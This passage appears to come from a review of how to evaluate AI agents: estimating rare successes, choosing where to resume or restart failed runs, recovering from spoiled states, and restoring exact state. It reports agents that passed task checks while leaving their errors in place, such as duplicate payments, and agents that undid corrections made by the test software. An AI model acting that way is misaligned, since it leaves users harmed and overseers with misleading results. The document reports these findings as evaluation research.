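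| Model | Broke into the first machine | Finished, of those that broke in | Finished overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K3 | 73.8% | 75.5% | 55.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 62.8% | 65.6% | 41.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 57.8% | 62.6% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 44.3% | 53.0% | 23.5% |

The third column of figures is the product of the first two. Reporting only the second would make GPT-5.6-Luna look more than twice as successful as it was. The agent can reach the deeper machines only after breaking into the earlier ones, so these stages meet the conditions of subset simulation more closely than most agent tasks do.

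The middle column still differs from what an evaluator would get by placing every agent on the first machine and letting it continue. It covers only the networks where the agent had already succeeded once, and those may be easier throughout. An agent placed on the first machine would also have its full hour left.

*CyberGym-E2E* (2026) compares the two kinds of start on software flaws. Claude Opus 4.5, an older Anthropic model, fixed the flaw 82.3% of the time when evaluators gave it an input that crashed the program and the log of the crash. When it had to find the flaw first, it succeeded on 7.6% of tasks. Most of the drop comes from the search. The model found a crashing input on 24.9% of tasks, and on 19.2% it also produced a patch that stopped the crash and passed the program's tests. That is close to the 20.5% expected if it had fixed 82.3% of the crashes it found. The rest of the drop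 comes from a stricter requirement that the patch also fix the particular flaw chosen for the task. A model that finds and fixes a different real flaw fails this requirement, so 7.6% understates how often it can find and fix any flaw.

### Estimators that remove the bias

Højmark and colleagues suggested that evaluators borrow better methods from the study of rare events. Two groups have since applied such methods to language models. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes adaptive multilevel splitting, which is closely related to subset simulation. Both methods multiply conditional probabilities, but adaptive multilevel splitting sets the levels from the samples' scores, so evaluators don't have to choose milestones in advance.

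Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) use an exactly unbiased method in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. A model starts writing many responses to the same prompt, each weighted with an equal share of the total probability. At intervals, the software groups the unfinished responses by how likely they seem to lead to the rare event. It copies responses in sparse groups and removes some from crowded ones, keeping each group's total weight the same. The estimate is the combined weight of the finished responses in which the event occurred.

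For example, if one promising response has a weight of 1%, the software might make ten copies with a weight of 0.1% each. If three of them end in the event, they add 0.3% to the estimate. The software uses the groups only to choose where to focus its effort, so a response that reaches the event by an unexpected route still counts, which avoids the milestone method's bias. The weights also avoid the expert method's mistake, because they record exactly how much extra attention each response received.

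An unbiased method can still be imprecise. In one experiment, Liu and colleagues estimated how often a small model would write a toxic story from an innocent opening. About a million ordinary samples gave a reference rate of 1.24 in 100,000. One of the best versions of the method, with 14,336 samples per run, averaged 1.29 in 100,000 over 40 runs. But the typical spread between runs was 2.0 in 100,000, larger than the rate itself, so a single run could be far off. This version was still about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling. When the software grouped the responses at random, the method was about a fifth as efficient as ordinary sampling, and 91% of runs gave an estimate of zero.

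These experiments used single written responses, which are easy to copy halfway through. An agent in the middle of a cyberattack has changed files, started programs and logged in to other machines, and every copy would need its own version of all of that. The method also needs a way to recognise promising runs early. If evaluators can make these copies and recognise promising runs, they could restart an agent from the middle many times and still get an unbiased estimate of how often it would succeed alone.

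## Where a rerun of an AI agent should start

An evaluator who repeats only the failed step assumes that the agent went wrong at the step where the failure appeared. Suppose an agent fixing a program misunderstands the bug at step 3, edits the wrong file at step 5 and sees a test fail at step 7. If the evaluator restores the state from the end of step 6 and reruns the agent, the agent starts with the wrong diagnosis in its conversation history and the wrong edit on disk. It will probably fail again, even if it can handle step 7 well when the earlier steps are correct.

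### Measuring where a run was lost

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, tested this assumption by resuming failed coding runs from many different points. Each point has a prefix value, which is the probability that the agent succeeds if it continues from there with the steps it has left. The share of runs resumed from that point that succeed estimates this value. A failed run starts with a prefix value equal to the agent's usual pass rate on the task and ends at zero. For example, if the value is 50% at the start, 45% after step 2, 10% after step 3 and zero after step 7, most of the loss happened at step 3.

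The main agent used Qwen3.6-27B, a model that anyone can download, and had a limit of 100 steps per task. It attempted each of 150 software repair tasks eight times. The team studied failed runs only from the 21 tasks that the agent passed between two and six times, because a run's chance of success can't fall much on a task that the agent almost always fails.

For each of 47 failed runs, the team ran eight continuations from every fifth step up to step 50 and from every tenth step after that. Where the success rate fell by at least 25 percentage points between neighbouring tested steps, they tested the steps in between, then ran up to 32 continuations on each side of the largest fall. They also tested the steps that AI judges had marked as mistakes. This took about 331 continuations per failed run, or 15,576 in total.

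The largest drop in the success rate of continuations came a median 28% of the way through the run. In 35 of the 47 runs, it came no later than the agent's first edit, usually while the agent was still reading code. In one run, nine of 32 continuations from the end of step 5 succeeded. At step 6, the agent wrongly decided that the bug must be in a different part of the program and searched for that part. The search command itself was harmless, but none of the 32 continuations from the end of step 6 succeeded.

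Forty of the runs produced a visible sign of failure after the first edit, such as an error message or a failed test. According to Shen and colleagues' figures for each run, the largest drop in the agent's chance of success came before that sign in 32 of the 40. In 24 of them, the agent had already passed the "point of no return", the earliest step from which the team could be confident that its chance of success stayed below 15%. Resuming those 24 runs from the visible failure would have restarted the agent when it was already unlikely to succeed.

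In 30 of the 47 runs, there was no single step to go back to, because the agent's chance of success fell gradually and no one drop made up half of the loss. The method is also imprecise, even with hundreds of continuations per run. When the team simulated the procedure on the measured curves, the procedure found the exact step of the largest drop only 28% of the time and came within three steps 47% of the time. The point of no return is easier to establish, because that only takes enough failed continuations.

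### What AI judges marked as the mistake

Having a model read the transcript and identify the first mistake would take far less computation. Shen and colleagues asked four OpenAI models to do this for the 47 failed runs. The models produced 162 labels, one for each time a model marked a step. For about two thirds of the labels, the measured probability of success did not fall at the marked step. Only seven labels marked the step with the largest drop.

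The two-thirds figure is weaker evidence against the labels than it seems. Of the 162 labels, 43 came after the point of no return, when the agent's chance of success was already close to zero and could hardly fall further. For the other labels, the team often had only 16 continuations on each side of a step. With samples that small, a real drop from 35% to 25% would look like no drop about a third of the time. Large drops would usually still have shown up, but the team found a drop of 20 percentage points or more at only nine of the 162 labels.

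A human annotator with a software engineering background did not clearly do better. The probability of success did not drop at five of the ten steps tested from that person's labels. The two newest AI judges also marked a "mistake" in eight of ten successful runs, so using them to decide when to start again would often discard good work. In a calculation based on the measured curves, starting again wherever a judge marked a mistake lowered the expected success rate by 3 to 8 points.

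### Starting again or carrying on

Shen and colleagues also compared two kinds of rerun directly. In this comparison, a "restart" begins the task again in a clean environment, with no memory of the earlier attempt and only the steps left from the original limit of 100. The team looked for the first point in each failed run where a restart seemed at least 10 percentage points more likely to succeed than continuing. They found such a point in 30 of the 47 runs and made eight restarts for each of those 30.

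| Failed runs | Fresh start with the remaining budget | Continuing from the same point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 30 | 39% | 26% |
| 13 where the point was step 0 | 26% | 27% |
| 17 where the point came later | 49% | 25% |

The two kinds of rerun are identical at step 0, so the close match in the second row is a useful check on the method. The main comparison is in the last row, where fresh starts succeeded about twice as often as partial reruns. In one of those runs, the estimated chance of success from step 19 was zero, but seven of eight fresh starts succeeded.

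The team chose the 30 points because they looked favourable to fresh starts, so these results don't show that fresh starts are better in general. The other 17 runs had no such point, often because too few steps were left for a new attempt once the agent's chances had collapsed. A second, weaker agent also tended to lose its tasks early and gradually, but it had less to gain from fresh starts because it seldom finished a task quickly.

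A third option is to go back only part of the way. In *AgentRewind*, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built software that lets an agent choose an earlier point in its own run, restores its files and conversation to that point, and adds a note about what went wrong. They compared this with continuing the run and with starting again, which also included notes from earlier attempts. Their main test was MettleBench, a set of 82 engineering tasks with hidden checklists.

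| Test and model | Continue | Start again with notes | Go back partway with notes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MettleBench, GPT-5.4 | 62% | 78% | 88% |
| MettleBench, GPT-5.4 mini | 34% | 43% | 51% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, GPT-5.4 | 79% | 71% | 83% |

Whenever the checker rejected a MettleBench submission, it reported the first requirement that the submission had failed. The agent could keep submitting until it failed the same requirement five times in a row, so none of these figures is the success rate of a single unaided attempt.

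One MettleBench task shows why going back partway can work best. The agent had to repair a software library and catalogue its test files, six of which were deliberately malformed and had to stay that way. In one run, the agent repaired the library but then ran a script that overwrote the six files. It continued from there but could not recreate them exactly. Starting again restored the files but discarded the finished repairs, and none of 26 attempts met every requirement. In the third run, the agent made the same mistake, went back to just before the script, kept its repairs and finished the task.

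On Terminal-Bench 2.0, starting again solved seven fewer of the 89 tasks than continuing did. Perhaps failed attempts at those tasks left less lasting damage, so a reset mainly discarded useful work. The gap is also small enough that it might not reappear in another set of runs.

*Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict the coding study. It used 83 failed runs of EvoCUA-32B, an agent that operates a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. A language model read each run and marked where the agent first went wrong. Resuming a run worked better than starting again, whether the agent resumed from the step before the error, a random earlier step or a step the language model recommended. The advantage was largest when the agent had one more attempt and shrank as the number of attempts rose to five.

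The two results are compatible because Bang and colleagues resumed from before the apparent mistake, while Shen and colleagues compared continuing with restarting at points where a fresh start already looked better. Continuing is better whenever the prefix value is higher than a fresh start's chance of success.

That can happen only so often without help from the evaluator. Averaged over all of an agent's runs on a task, the prefix value at step 10 equals the pass rate, because continuing every run from there reproduces the agent's normal results. Runs that go on to fail have, on average, prefix values no higher than that. So, on average, continuing failed runs from step 10 can't beat a fresh start with the full original budget unless the evaluator allows extra steps or uses hindsight to choose a good point to continue from.

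In Bang and colleagues' study, the model that marked the errors had read the whole failed run, so it had hindsight. Someone who just wants the task done should use that hindsight. But the success rate of the reruns then leaves out the agent's chance of reaching a good starting point by itself, so it isn't the agent's success rate on the whole task.

### Spoiled states and corrected states

The choice of starting point can therefore bias a score in either direction. A rerun from a state the agent has already spoiled understates how well it can do the task, although it fairly tests whether the agent can recover from that mistake. If the evaluator corrects the state first, the rerun can overstate the agent's ability, because an agent working alone would have to notice and fix the mistake.

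*SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) measured how well agents cope with spoiled states, using 129 states collected just after an AI agent had made an error, such as turning on roaming for the wrong phone line. Twelve models produced 5,760 continuations from these states, each with one of four levels of help: none, a notice that an earlier action was wrong, the location of that action, or a plan for repairing it.

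The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, fully recovered 16% of the time without help and 27% with a repair plan. Across all the models, the rates were 2% and 5%. Telling the models that there was an error, or even where it was, made almost no difference for most of them.

These rates are low partly because the standard was strict. To count as a full recovery, the agent had to fix the error, leave protected data intact, finish the task and, if there was a user, tell them about the error. Also, 15 of the 129 errors were impossible to fix, and for another 57 nobody had established whether a fix existed. But even on errors with a known fix, the best model with a repair plan fully recovered only 54% of the time in the two test environments it ran in. Most continuations also began from another model's error, so the results don't show how often each model would recover from its own.

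The agent often finished the task without repairing the damage. In AppWorld, a simulated set of personal apps, 84 continuations passed the original task's test, but 40 of them left the error in place, in some cases a duplicate payment. An evaluator who resumes a run after an error therefore needs a separate check that the error is gone.

Even when the testing software corrects the state for the agent, the agent sometimes undoes the correction. This happened at least once in 20 of 180 runs in a control experiment. Dokme and colleagues report this control separately from the runs in which the agent had to make the repair, and other evaluators should do the same.

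In the other studies, too, agents seldom repaired a spoiled state without help. Zhuang and colleagues took 50 runs that had got stuck on the same requirement and restarted the agent exactly where each had stopped. The agent succeeded in 8% of the runs by continuing and in 30% when it could go back to an earlier point. Bang and colleagues pushed agents off course by one or more steps and found that EvoCUA-32B returned to the earlier state less than 1% of the time when it wasn't told to.

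Explicit instructions raised the rate of successful returns by about 18 points on average across the models in that study. Error notices had only a small effect in *SecondChance*, but these instructions told the agent which earlier state to restore, so they were closer to a repair plan than to a notice. When agents had to restore states themselves during whole tasks, overall success rose by 1 to 3 points for two models and fell by about as much for two others. With only two runs per model, those changes could easily be due to chance.

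A saved state can also be a bad starting point even if the software restores it perfectly. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) gives an example in which an agent saves an approved version of a document and later saves another version that fails a check. Software that always restores the latest save will resume from the rejected version. If the agent then repairs that version, the finished document will look fine and won't show that the run resumed from the wrong place. Before resuming the ten-step test at step 7, the evaluator should therefore confirm that the results of steps 1 to 6 were right.

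### Restoring the exact state

Continuations can estimate a prefix value only if they start from the same state the original run had reached at that point. To rebuild each state, Shen and colleagues reran the recorded commands in a fresh container (an isolated copy of the computing environment). After every step, they compared the output and changed files with the original record, ignoring harmless differences such as timestamps.

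Of 94 runs, 70 (74%) passed this check at every step. The other 24 printed values that changed each time, such as random tokens, or listed the same items in a different order. Their first mismatch came at a median of step 17. The team dropped these 24 runs because continuing from a different state would have measured something else.

Dropping runs that can't be replayed can skew the sample. Among longer runs, 60% of those in which the agent had submitted an answer could be replayed, compared with 90% of those in which it had run out of steps. The team replaced each dropped run with another from the same group, which keeps the mix of groups roughly right but can't correct for differences between replayable and unreplayable runs within a group.

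Agents that use a screen are harder to replay, because a click can miss if a window opens a moment late. To build their test of whether agents can return to an earlier state, Bang and colleagues replayed each successful run three times and kept it only if it succeeded every time. About 64% of their recordings passed. After an agent claimed to have returned to an earlier state, they also replayed the rest of the original actions and checked that the task still succeeded, in case something not visible on the screen, such as a setting, had changed.

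The agent's conversation history has to match its files too. When Zhuang and colleagues rolled back the conversation but not the files, the history described an earlier version of the files. Success on MettleBench fell from 88% to 44%, below the 62% for agents that simply continued. Restoring only the files gave 66%, hardly better than continuing.

The software restores only the files in the agent's working folder, so it can't unsend an email or cancel a payment made through an outside service. If a task includes actions like these, an evaluator who wants to rerun it from the middle needs simulated services that can be reset along with the files.

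### The remaining budget and killed runs

If an agent has a limit of 100 steps and the evaluator resumes it after step 60, it should get 40 more. With another 100, it would have 160 steps, and its results would no longer show how the original run might have ended. The full allowance is useful, though, for finding out whether the agent was taking the wrong approach or just needed more steps.

Shen and colleagues gave each continuation only the steps remaining under the limit, and 31% of continuations ran out and counted as failures. The share was 62% when the original run had also hit the limit and 6% when it had not. The team then repeated part of the experiment on ten runs, allowing the full 100 steps from every starting point. In four runs the largest drop moved later, in two of them to the very end. Some of what looked like bad decisions was therefore a shortage of steps. The weaker agent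 ran out more often, in 58% of its continuations.

When a run is killed, as with other crashes, the question is whether the agent or the test caused it. Shen and colleagues excluded and reran 178 continuations in which the system had killed a process, mostly for using too much memory. Most came from one task where the obvious wrong fix creates an endless loop. The agent's own mistake caused those crashes, so they should have counted as failures, and replacing them could only raise the estimated chance of success. The 178 continuations were about 1% of the total, so the effect on the whole study is small, but it could be large for that task.

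### Reruns that agree because everything fails

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) show in *SAME WINNERS, DIFFERENT SUCCESS RATES* that consistent results from rerunning an agent several times from the same saved state can mislead evaluators into thinking they have found the best way to recover. They took saved states from 12 failed runs and tried three ways to recover from each: retry the step, verify the current result, or hand the task to another agent. They tested each combination eight times with each of three models, for a total of 864 reruns.

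The researchers split the attempts into two sets and checked whether the same action did best in both, counting ties. With one attempt per action, the sets agreed 85.4% of the time for the model GPT-5.6 Luna, but the actions that did best in the first set succeeded only 1.4% of the time in the second. In every case of agreement, all three actions had failed in both sets and so tied for best. With four attempts per action, agreement fell to 66.7%, while the success rate stayed at 1.4%.

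Agreement can hide the success rate even when some actions work. Suppose one action succeeds 90% of the time and another 80%. If the evaluator tries each once, the first wins 18% of the time (0.9 × 0.2), the second wins 8% of the time (0.1 × 0.8), and they tie the other 74%. Two actions that succeed 20% and 10% of the time give the same three figures. Xu and colleagues prove that this holds for any number of attempts. Evaluators can't tell the two cases apart from data on which action won, however much they collect, so they need to report how often each action succeeded.

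They also need to report why the reruns failed. In this experiment, 487 of the 864 reruns ended because the model did not follow the required recovery procedure, and only 364 produced a result from the program that checks the task. The 487 count as failures when measuring whether this particular system recovers, but they provide little evidence about whether retrying, verifying or handing over would have fixed the original problem.
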